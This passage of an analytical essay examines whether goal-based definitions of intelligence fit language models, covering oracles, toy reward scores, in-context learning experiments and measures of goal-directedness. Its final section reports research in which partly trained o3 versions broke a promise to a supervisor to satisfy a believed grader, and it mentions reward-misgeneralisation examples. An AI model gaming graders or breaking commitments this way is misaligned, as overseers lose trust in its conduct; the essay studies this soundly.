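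He is right that the oracle cannot persuade someone like Sutton, because the example appeals to the reader's judgement about a case and works only for readers who share that judgement. But philosophers often test definitions this way, and if most people think a definition gets a clear case wrong, that counts against it, at least on Carnap's test of similarity to the ordinary concept. The oracle may not be a clear case, though. People may call it intelligent because they picture a wise mind behind the answers, and some would change their verdict if the answers came from an enormous lookup table.

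Conner's objection also concerns *general* intelligence, which line 4 does not mention. Elsewhere in the same comment, he complains that Chen and his colleagues use "intelligence" and "general intelligence" interchangeably, and the oracle passage seems to have this fault too, since it concludes only that models can "count as intelligent". This is a problem for people who want to show that general intelligence has arrived, but not for the argument against goal-based definitions. Even if general intelligence requires forming new goals, an oracle without goals could have a lot of some narrower kind of intelligence, and a definition that gave it no intelligence would still be wrong.

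In a comment on the same page, Daniel Story observes that Chen and his colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and then dismiss motor control as a human peculiarity. One could raise the same difficulty about goals. Deciding what to work on next is a cognitive task that people do every day, so a system that could not do it would lack one of the abilities their definition covers.

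An unnamed commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objected more directly to the oracle comparison. The commenter argued that the ancient Greeks believed a god spoke through the Delphic oracle, so its passivity was a way of dealing with people that was chosen for a purpose, and a language model has no such purposes. This is reasonable as history, but Chen and his colleagues stipulated what they meant by the oracle and could drop the name without changing the argument.

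The same commenter gives two better arguments. We call a response intelligent only relative to some goal it serves, and the commenter holds that a system is intelligent only if that goal is its own. On this view, a calculator has no intelligence of its own because it serves its user's goals. The first claim is sound, as Pinker's basketball tactics illustrated, but it doesn't follow that the goal must be the system's own. A pupil who solves an equation because her teacher told her to is working towards someone else's goal, and the intelligence is still hers. The commenter could answer that she has adopted the teacher's goal, but then her intelligence would depend on whether she cares about that goal, which seems irrelevant once she has solved the equation.

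The commenter also argues that a general intelligence must handle novel, open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task and it has to work out what is worth doing. Without that capacity, a system's abilities are a "mere menu" from which someone else must choose. A good oracle will answer well if a user asks which goals are worth pursuing, but it cannot raise the matter unasked. That is a serious limitation in an assistant or a colleague, though it looks more like a lack of initiative than a lack of intelligence. A reply below the comment attributes the limitation to commercial choice, arguing that companies want predictable products and that researchers have already built agents that set their own goals.

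*Nature* also published replies that attack other parts of the case. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the inference from good answers to intelligence, which is the usual support for line 4. Vannacci argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas the statistical mechanism that a language model's builders designed already sufficiently explains its behaviour. On this view, evidence of machine intelligence would have to be behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. This standard seems too strict, because nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent if neuroscientists explained every human thought in terms of cells and chemicals.

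Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* cites Legg and Hutter's definition as a standard that current systems fail. The three say that language models lack persistent goals, among other faults, and they list "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original criteria for general intelligence. Their reasoning is close to lines 1 to 3 of the argument, and they accept its conclusion. Yet Legg and Hutter's formula contains no term for autonomy or for the persistence of a system's goals. Legg and Hutter's prose gives the three some support, since it describes an agent actively pursuing an objective, but they need a separate argument for counting autonomy.

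### Whether intelligence without an objective would be invisible

Legg and Hutter considered intelligence without goals and set it aside. They allowed that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" but have no objective to apply its intelligence to, or no desire to use it in a way that affects its surroundings. In either case, they wrote, the intelligence would be unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence.

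An oracle is a counterexample to both claims. A tester can ask it a thousand questions, compare the replies with an answer key, and find that 990 are right. She needs a standard of success to mark the replies, but the standard is hers, and she doesn't have to find out whether the oracle wanted to be right. The oracle's answers can also have practical consequences. If a doctor asks it about a rare drug interaction and changes a prescription because of the answer, the answer has affected the patient's treatment, even though the oracle had no goal concerning the patient.

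Legg and Hutter's claim does hold for a different imaginary system, one that could answer every question but never responds. Nobody could detect its intelligence by watching its behaviour, because it produces no output. Legg and Hutter mention lacking output and lacking an objective together, but chatbots produce output without having an objective.

Legg and Hutter might respond that giving correct answers counts as pursuing an objective. On this loose reading, a calculator has the objective of producing correct sums, and a language model has the objective of producing likely text. The claim about unobservable intelligence would then hold, but only because almost anything that produces useful output would have an objective. Line 2 of the argument would be false for the same reason. Legg and Hutter had reason to prefer the loose reading, since they wanted their measure to cover chatbots and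 prediction algorithms.

### Why the formal measure can score any system

The main reply to this argument is that Legg and Hutter's formula does not depend on what a system wants. Any policy counts as an agent, however it arrives at its actions. Their examples include an algorithm that outputs the digits of √e and a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The algorithm's output does not depend on its input, but it still has an expected reward in every environment and therefore a universal intelligence. The same is true of a chatbot, so the objection that it has no score fails against Legg and Hutter's measure, though it may hold against definitions that require a system to have its own goals.

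A tester has to decide how to connect a chatbot to an environment. She might write each observation and reward as text and treat the chatbot's reply as its action. She also has to decide how much of the earlier conversation to include. If she clears the conversation after every round, the chatbot cannot learn that one of its replies keeps earning a reward, and its score will be lower. If she includes the whole record each time, it may learn this. The same model can therefore get two different scores, because the policy being tested includes the program that assembles the text.

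Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave this reply in an online exchange about his paraphrase of Legg and Hutter, which referred to performing well on tasks instead of achieving goals in environments. A commenter thought the two formulations differed, and gave the example of a child who completes Raven's Progressive Matrices "without particular interest or inclination to do so". In these puzzles the child picks the shape that continues a pattern, and psychologists regard them as among the best single tests of general mental ability. The child does well on the task but is hardly achieving a goal of her own.

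Ngo answered that Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment, so an environment is much the same as a task. Each correct answer earns the child a reward, whether or not she wants it. The commenter had not known this and became less sure that they disagreed.

Ngo's answer works for a bored child who solves the puzzles anyway. Another bored child might tick boxes at random to get out of the room sooner. She earns few rewards and so gets a low score, though she may be just as good at seeing patterns. Putting the goal in the environment guarantees that both children have a score, but not that the score reflects what they can do.

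Ngo and the commenter both ended up wanting a different definition from Legg and Hutter's. The commenter thought of human intelligence as a set of traits that tend to occur together, such as working memory and pattern recognition, and disliked that Legg and Hutter make intelligence beneficial by definition. In some social situations, someone who is visibly less clever may win more trust and so do better, and it seems odd to conclude that this person must be more intelligent. Ngo agreed that a definition in terms of mental processes such as planning and abstraction would be more useful, even if it ranked every possible agent in the same order as Legg and Hutter's does.

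### A toy score

A small calculation shows how much difference the second child's attitude can make. It uses three environments, each lasting 100 rounds, with a reward of 1/100 for each successful round. In the first, the system answers yes-or-no questions of fact and gets the reward for true answers. In the second, it answers the same kind of questions but gets the reward for false answers. In the third, it has to find out which of two levers always gives the reward and which never does. The calculation gives these environments weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, as if they took one, two and three bits to describe, and ignores all others.

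Three systems take the test. The *indifferent expert* gives the true answer to every question and ignores rewards. It scores 1 when true answers are rewarded and 0 when false answers are rewarded. Knowing the truth doesn't help it choose a lever, so it picks at random and scores 0.5. The *keen expert* has the same knowledge but seeks reward. When false answers are rewarded, it loses about five rounds before it starts reversing its answers, and it loses about as many while trying out the levers. The *keen novice* also seeks reward but knows no facts, so it can only guess at the questions. Feedback doesn't help there because every question is new.

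| System | True answers pay | False answers pay | One lever pays | Total, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Total, weights 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent expert | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Keen expert | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Keen novice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.494 | 0.6625 |

With the original weights, the indifferent expert's total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.5625. The keen expert gets about 0.856. The two know the same things, so the gap comes entirely from how they respond to reward. The keen novice gets about 0.494, a little less than the indifferent expert. If the lever environment has the largest weight, as in the last column, the novice scores 0.6625 and the indifferent expert 0.5, although neither system has changed. The total mixes knowledge with a disposition to seek reward, and the weights determine how much each contributes.

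Under the actual formula, the weights would be closer to those in the last column, and much more lopsided. An environment's program has to determine when to give a reward, so an environment that rewards true answers about history must contain the answers or some means of producing them. A key to 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions adds about 100 bits to the description, which leaves the environment with almost no weight. The lever environment needs only a very short program. Factual knowledge would count for about as little as Deep Blue's skill at chess, unless the reference machine (the idealised computer whose programs set the description lengths) already had an encyclopaedia built in.

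An environment that rewards false answers has almost the same description as one that rewards true answers, because the program needs only an added "not". Suppose the two have equal weights of 0.375, and the lever keeps its 0.125. The indifferent expert's total is now 0.375 + 0 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. Despite its knowledge, the expert scores no better than a system that tosses a coin in every round, which earns half the reward in each environment and also totals 0.4375.

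A theorem in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) supports this point for the full measure, provided environments can give negative rewards as well as positive ones. The paper shows that certain reference machines make the measure symmetric about zero, and that any agent that ignores rewards then scores exactly 0. Each environment has a mirror image in which every reward becomes an equal punishment. An agent that ignores rewards acts identically in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. On such a machine, a flawless oracle that ignored rewards would score the same as a stone. Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value of the score, since some agents score below zero, but the oracle would still score 0. Their result depends on choosing a suitable reference machine, so it doesn't prove that the oracle scores as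 badly on every version of the measure.

Legg and Hutter could defend these results. They distinguish static tests, which measure what someone knows and can solve at once, from dynamic tests, in which the tester gives feedback and watches the person adapt. They prefer dynamic tests because static ones penalise people who have had little schooling. They also write that dealing immediately with a difficult problem is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. On this view, the indifferent expert is merely well educated, because it makes the same losing reply a hundred times in a row, which we don't expect of an intelligent creature. The novice who finds the lever has shown more of the ability that the measure is meant to assess.

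This defence succeeds if the expert *cannot* learn from feedback, but fails if the expert can learn and the feedback gives it no reason to change what it does. Similarly, a cat that knows a trick may not perform it for a treat when it isn't hungry. In the toy example, both possibilities produce the same actions and scores, so the low score doesn't show which is true. The difference matters because a system that cannot learn will stay as it is, while one that lacks a reason to act might do much better as soon as someone gives it one.

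### How real models respond to rewards in the prompt

No real chatbot is as indifferent as the imaginary expert. Researchers have tested whether a language model can improve by reading its earlier attempts and the reward for each, while the numbers inside the model stay fixed. They call this in-context reinforcement learning. If it works well, a chatbot that sees its past rewards will behave more like the keen expert.

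In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 problems from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. After each attempt, they added the attempt and its rewards to the next prompt. Over 50 rounds, the model found a correct solution to 90% of the problems. It solved 49% when they drew many separate answers and kept the best one, and 47% when it criticised and revised its own work in words. Performance fell when they removed the rewards.

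The rewards in that experiment came from GPT-4.1 itself, which rated how promising each step looked, so they gave the model no information about the tester's wishes that it could not have worked out alone. Another experiment is more relevant to the toy score. Models wrote abstracts for scientific papers that had appeared after their training, and were rewarded for overlap with the real abstract, which gave them information they lacked. The model that saw its rewards kept improving for 200 rounds, while other methods soon stopped improving.

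Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached a very different conclusion by changing the rewards. They had Qwen-3.5-9B attempt each programming problem 50 times, and showed it past attempts with the share of tests that each had passed. In one condition they flipped the rewards, so that the best attempts had the worst scores. A system that sought reward should then have imitated its failures, but the model improved almost as much as it did with true rewards, and performed much better than when it saw no past attempts. Random rewards, or none, also made little difference.

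They then held the record of attempts fixed and compared conditions for six models on two sets of programming problems, a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, the record didn't help. In 133, it helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well as true ones. The model did best with the true rewards in only 14 pairs. Another measurement suggests why. Seeing an attempt made Qwen more likely to produce it again, and attaching a reward changed this effect by at most about 14%. The change was in the right direction, so the model was making some use of the rewards.

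The test with flipped rewards resembles the toy environment that rewards false answers, and Qwen behaved in it like the indifferent expert. But the prompt also told Qwen that it was solving a programming task, and a sensible programmer who saw good code with a score of zero might well trust the code over the score. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, none with more than 100 billion parameters, so their results do not rule out a stronger response to reward in the leading models of late 2026. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a model which improves as rewards accumulate is improving because of them.

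In "bandit" experiments, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compares options with neutral labels and options whose labels suggest which is best. Meaningful labels made language models explore less, which helped when the labels pointed to the right option and severely hurt performance when they misled. Models also explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were positive, even though the two versions were formally equivalent. The experiments were simple and need repeating before they can support firm statistical conclusions. If the effects hold up, a chatbot's score will depend partly on how the tester labels the options and presents the rewards.

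In Song's and Kwon's main experiments, the prompt stated the task in words, so the models did not have to infer the tester's goal from rewards alone. Real chatbots probably fall between the indifferent expert and the keen one, depending on the model and the task.

### Stating the goal in words

If a system doesn't work out what the tester wants, the tester can simply tell it. Legg and Hutter avoided this because they could not assume that an agent understands language, but chatbots do. One could therefore revise the measure so that every environment begins with a true statement of what earns reward.

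Suppose the indifferent expert follows instructions, as chatbots generally do, but still has no interest in reward. If told to give false answers where they are rewarded, it scores 1. If told to find the rewarding lever and keep choosing it, it can use the record of earlier rounds to do so and score about 0.95. Its total under the original weights rises from 0.5625 to about 0.869. The keen expert also reaches 0.869, because it no longer spends five rounds discovering that false answers are rewarded. The keen novice stays at 0.494, because it can't follow an instruction to answer truthfully when it doesn't know the answers. With the lever weighted most heavily, the indifferent expert now beats the novice by 0.85 to 0.6625. Systems with the same knowledge get the same score, and the novice no longer wins by being keener.

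Legg and Hutter's formula already includes environments that give instructions in English, because an observation can be a sentence. These environments have little influence on the total because they require longer programs, which the formula gives less weight, and because environments without instructions are also counted. The repair therefore requires leaving out environments or changing their weights, which departs from the original measure. It also gives up comparisons with animals and with programs that have no language.

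Telling a system what the task is means the test no longer measures whether the system can discover the task itself, which is also worth knowing. People value an employee who notices what needs doing, and the commenter who called an oracle's abilities a menu had this in mind. A tester could measure both abilities by running each environment twice, with and without the instruction, and reporting two scores. In the toy example, the scores differ by about 0.31 for the indifferent expert, 0.01 for the keen expert and zero for the novice. A large difference means the system can do the task but does not take it up from rewards alone.

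Instructions do not entirely remove the effect of disposition, because a system must be disposed to follow them, and a base model is not. A chatbot trained to be honest might refuse to give false medical answers, and so score badly on a task it could easily do. A model that accepts an instruction may still fail to follow it. When Kwon and colleagues told Qwen to try something meaningfully different from its earlier attempts, about 30% of its programs still matched an earlier one, compared with 30.5% without the instruction.

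A tester who suspects that a system can do better may try other wordings and record the best result. This gives a fairer estimate of what the system can do, but the tester may end up doing part of the task. For example, if the tester changes "find the lever that pays" to "choose the left lever", the system no longer has to search and has almost nothing left to do.

The repair answers much of the original argument as it applies to chatbots. If the tester assigns the goals and states them clearly, a system that answers questions well scores well on "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and line 3 is false. The argument still applies to the formula with rewards alone, where a low score may mean only that the system ignored the rewards. The argument also depends on line 4 when used against Sutton's version, which requires the goals to be the system's own, and Sutton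 denies line 4. Better scores will not settle that disagreement, because he already accepts that the answers can be good. His opponents would have to show either that chatbots do have goals, or that "intelligence" is a more useful word when it covers systems without them.

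## Whether a language model has goals

A language model's training has a target, low prediction error, but it doesn't follow that the finished model is trying to reach it. Training is the easiest place to look for a goal, and Patel looked there when he suggested to Sutton that a language model aims to predict the next token.

### The target of training

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how a base model learns. The model's parameters, the numbers inside it, start out random. A training program gives the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Elephants don't play", and the model returns a probability for every possible next token. At first it may rank "purple" highest. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, "chess", and calculates an error. It then works backwards through the network to find which small change to each parameter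 would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After a vast number of repetitions with different sentences, the model gives "chess" a high probability.

The training program uses the error to adjust the model, but the error is never part of the model's input. In ordinary use, nobody calculates an error, because there is no correct continuation to compare the model's output with.

A trained system could still have come to pursue low error for its own sake. Such a system could lower its error while generating text by steering towards something easy to predict, such as one word repeated forever. Steering could not have lowered its error in training, because the text was already written. Base models do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, especially when the program always picks the most probable token. A simpler explanation is that each repetition makes another one more likely, as it does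 in the texts they learned from. When the program draws tokens at random, a base model that has read the opening of a detective story usually continues the story.

Likewise, a system trained on rewards may not have the rewarded outcome as its goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. It also mentions a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Both programs did well in training, so their training scores could not show what they had learned. To decide whether a trained system has a goal, and which one, we need an account of what having a goal involves.

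### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Rich Sutton asked whether a thermostat has a goal and took his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that having a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards a system. A resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its switch and wiring. Sutton counts a system as goal-seeking if its outcomes are more useful for understanding it than its mechanisms.

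The test gives different results for a base model, a chatbot and a language-model agent asked for a cheap train from Leeds to Bristol. Anyone who expects the base model to help the traveller will often be wrong, and would do better to ask what kind of text usually follows such a request. Assuming that the chatbot is trying to answer the question lets an observer predict a great deal, including that the reply will be about trains even if the traveller misspells both cities, and that it will be in French if she asks for French. Nobody could make these predictions by doing arithmetic on billions of parameters. Knowing the agent's goal lets an observer predict even more. If the first booking site is down, the observer can foresee that the agent will probably try a second, without knowing which commands it will write.

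A chatbot seems to pass the test that Sutton gave in 2016, although in 2025 he denied that next-token prediction gives language models a goal. He could defend the later view by saying that a chatbot writes what a helpful person would probably have written, rather than that it tries to give the right answer. Both descriptions predict an on-topic reply, but only the first predicts that the chatbot will repeat popular mistakes. The first description fits base models best, and fits less well when developers have trained a model on whether its answers were right, since such a model may solve a problem in a way that few people would have written down.

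Under Dennett's intentional stance, even a thermostat can have a goal, and whether something has goals depends partly on who is looking. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency in general emerges from social interactions and can change with the observer and the legal setting. It warns that companies may benefit from calling their models agents, because this shifts some of the blame for failures from the company to the model. This is a good reason to be careful with the word. But on Dennett's account, observers can't attribute goals however they like, because some descriptions predict behavior better than others.

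*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* takes a stricter view. It holds that a language model has no aims of its own, that its apparent aims come from the people who wrote its training data, and that drawing a token at random is not a choice. The paper is right about the randomness. If the program wrongly names Paris as a capital once in a thousand attempts, nothing has decided to give the wrong answer. However, a chatbot can do most of its work without randomness, by always using its most probable token, so the case for its having goals does not depend on the random draw. The paper is mainly about moral responsibility, which plausibly requires more than a goal. Deep Blue, for example, can naturally be described as trying to win, though few people would hold it responsible for anything.

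### Characters with goals, written by a model without them

Another answer is that the goals belong to the characters a model writes, not to the model itself. In the detective story, the detective wants to find the murderer, and the murderer wants to get away. A base model writes both parts, so it would be odd to credit it with either goal. The pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea in a 2022 essay, *Simulators*, which compares the model to a set of physical laws, which have no goals, and the characters to the things that move about under those laws.

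Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar case in *Nature* in 2023, describing chatbots as playing roles. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has normally picked one, but a chatbot that says this need not have. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. The character it plays claims to have an object in mind, but the system may only have narrowed the range of possible continuations.

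This view is convincing for a base model, because the same parameters produce heroes, villains and railway timetables equally readily. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose extra training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more probable than all the others. The chatbot plays that character across millions of conversations, which makes the model difficult to distinguish from the character. Some differences remain, since users can sometimes talk a chatbot into another role, and Perrier and Bennett observed that small changes of wording can alter its apparent aims.

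The distinction between a language model and the character it plays has less practical effect when the model acts as an agent. Unlike a novelist writing about a thief, a program that plays one and has the password to somebody's bank account may really take the money. Even if only the character wanted the money, the combined system of model and character still pursued it. A definition of intelligence as achieving goals could apply to that combined system even if it is unclear what each part wants.

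### What a bacterium has that a chatbot lacks

Embodied theories of mind require much more than useful predictions. They hold that thought develops from a living body's interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a theory that equates the mind with information processing could easily count language models as agents. They think such a theory defines agency too loosely, because it can't distinguish reaching for a bicycle from being blown into it by the wind. Their own account sets three conditions for agency and treats a bacterium swimming towards sugar as a clear case that meets them.

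*Individuality* requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and so to mark itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium does this by building its own membrane and the chemicals inside it, whereas ChatGPT depends on engineers and data centres to exist. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the fixed network of operations or the hardware underneath. An agent program that keeps notes in a file has something more like a continuing history, but it doesn't produce or repair itself by acting.

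*Normativity* requires a system's standards of success to come from its own need to keep going. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it because of how the bacterium is made. A language model doesn't risk its survival in this way, and its standards came from a measure of error that somebody else chose. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that chatbots can often find a mistake in their earlier output when asked, yet don't notice it unasked. This is less true of reasoning models, which now often catch and correct mistakes as they work. But better self-correction wouldn't satisfy the condition, because the model's standard would still have come from outside.

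*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a nurse looking after a hospital patient. The nurse's work serves the patient's needs, but it isn't the patient's action. A base model or chatbot mostly fails this condition because it only responds to prompts. Feeding its output back in helps a little, and adding memory, planning, tools and self-checking helps more, so an agent program partly meets the condition. Barandiaran and Almendros still conclude that such a program isn't a genuine agent, because it fails the other two conditions. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a library that talks. Its output resembles purposeful behaviour because people with purposes wrote the texts it learned from.

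This account supports the premise that chatbots have no goals, but it also denies goals to most other AI systems. Deep Blue didn't maintain itself or set its own standards, and neither would AIXI, which takes its rewards from the environment. If having a goal requires a precarious body, goal-based definitions give the wrong result for nearly every system that AI researchers have built, and chatbots are no longer a special problem.

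In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), van Lier and Muñoz-Gil take a middle position that doesn't require an agent to be alive or conscious. They describe agents as systems that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, though not whether to shed hair. An agent's actions depend on its surroundings, the range of things it can do, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and its actions change all of these in turn. They judged that the language models of 2024 fell short, but thought that agency might come from combining Park and colleagues' simulated characters, which build up memories, with Coscientist, which uses a language model to plan and run chemistry experiments. An AI agent that has spent a month on one project, with notes on what failed, has some individual history in this sense, while a chatbot that begins every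 conversation afresh has almost none.

### A mouse, some cheese and a number

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea that goals are useful for predicting behaviour into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares a prediction that assumes a system acts at random with one that assumes it pursues a particular goal with some level of skill. The more the second prediction improves on the first, the higher the score.

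Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese on its left or right, each equally often. The mouse can see the cheese and goes one way or the other. Give it a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The probability that a cheese-seeking mouse goes the right way is then

P(towards cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β stands for skill. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. For any level of success, this formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves it, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. It keeps the prediction from assuming anything about the mouse except the goal and how well the mouse pursues it.

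If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting skill level makes the formula give 0.8 as well. The prediction's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each thing the mouse did, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting with a coin toss scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, about 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese.

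| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best prediction that assumes a goal | Coin-toss prediction | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row is correct, because a mouse that avoids the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, so the measure detects systematic avoidance as well as pursuit. They suggest adding a minus sign to scores for avoidance for anyone who wants to distinguish the two.

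The same calculation can help separate a goal assigned to a system from one of its own. For example, a booking agent might always have two trains to choose from, one cheaper and one faster. Half of its users ask for the cheaper train and half for the faster, and it always does as they ask. It therefore picks the cheaper train half the time, so its goal-directedness towards cheapness is zero. Its goal-directedness towards what each user asked for is 0.69 per booking, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that we will miss the goal-directedness of any system that follows instructions unless we include the instruction among the things the system might care about.

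They also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. A base model guessing the next word of a printed novel therefore scores zero for any goal about how the novel ends. It could score well for the goal of guessing correctly, because its guesses affect how many it gets right. A high score would confirm that the training worked but wouldn't show that the model cares about accuracy.

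At the other extreme, the measure becomes trivial if the goal can be the output itself, because any system with fixed behaviour can be described as having the goal of doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. For the score to be informative, the goal has to be some further effect of the text, such as a booked train. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to four in a small simulated world with a cliff, the best possible player's score fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

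The score measures evidence of goal-directedness in the situations tested. A low score may mean only that the tester chose the wrong goal, and the calculation probably takes too much computation for large systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a simpler approach, which checks whether a system's behaviour looks nearly optimal for many goals that give a reward in only a few situations. This approach, too, was tested mainly in toy worlds.

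### Ability and willingness

A mouse that misses the cheese one time in five may have poor eyesight or may not be very hungry, and the mouse's score can't tell these apart. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given:

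goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. In this invented example, picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, the model measures well enough to average 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6. A model that measured badly but made full use of that ability would score 1, even if its towers were shorter.

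Finding out what a model could manage is difficult. In this task, models could ask for a block's height as often as they liked, and each reading was off by a random amount, typically around a tenth of the height. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated thousands of towers, choosing the blocks that a model with those errors would have thought tallest. They used the same method for three other tasks. In one, the model divided blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the program sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task combined all of these and left the heights unknown.

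Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The most common failing looked like a lack of effort. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened it.

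The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks, and in a similar order in a separate test of persistence, where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. However, the models are long out of date, and the results exclude the reasoning models of the time because they kept inventing the program's replies instead of waiting for them. The method is still useful, because it gives a tester a way to distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of ability.

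The method still covers only assigned goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model that scores 0.6 for building towers may be putting the rest of its effort toward another goal. People also balance assigned tasks against other goals, such as going home.

In 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had it navigate text mazes to a goal square. The model chose worse moves in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched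 the key first and reached the goal every time.

Then they removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. A system that pursued only the goal square would have ignored the key. Perhaps the model has learned from many descriptions of games that players pick up keys. If so, its behaviour is partly pursuit of the assigned goal and partly habit, and a score that measured only one of these would describe it badly.

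Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some mistakes that look aimless may be sensible given the goal's position on it. The result also weakens the claim that such a system merely reacts to its latest input, although the prompt had supplied the goal.

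### Goals that training may have put there

Whether a model has a goal of its own is harder to test, because a model that shares its developers' goals and one whose goal is a high score will usually do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and further trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

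A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. In both cases, it mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even though it believed the leadership wanted the opposite. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On a wider set of programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though more on some tests than on others.

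This makes it harder to separate a training target from a goal. The program that ran past its coin showed that training on rewards doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue reward, but here it seems to have pushed a model towards doing so. The behaviour also fits Dennett's test unusually well, because an observer who knew only what the model believed about the grader could predict whether it would keep its word. However, these were unfinished versions, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model may show in some settings but not others. Their definition also doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else.

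The finding is compatible with Kwon and colleagues' experiment, in which Qwen hardly responded to the rewards in its prompt. A model may fail to learn from a list of scores, which is what Kwon and colleagues tested, and still act on a belief about what earns a good score, which is what Højmark and colleagues tested.

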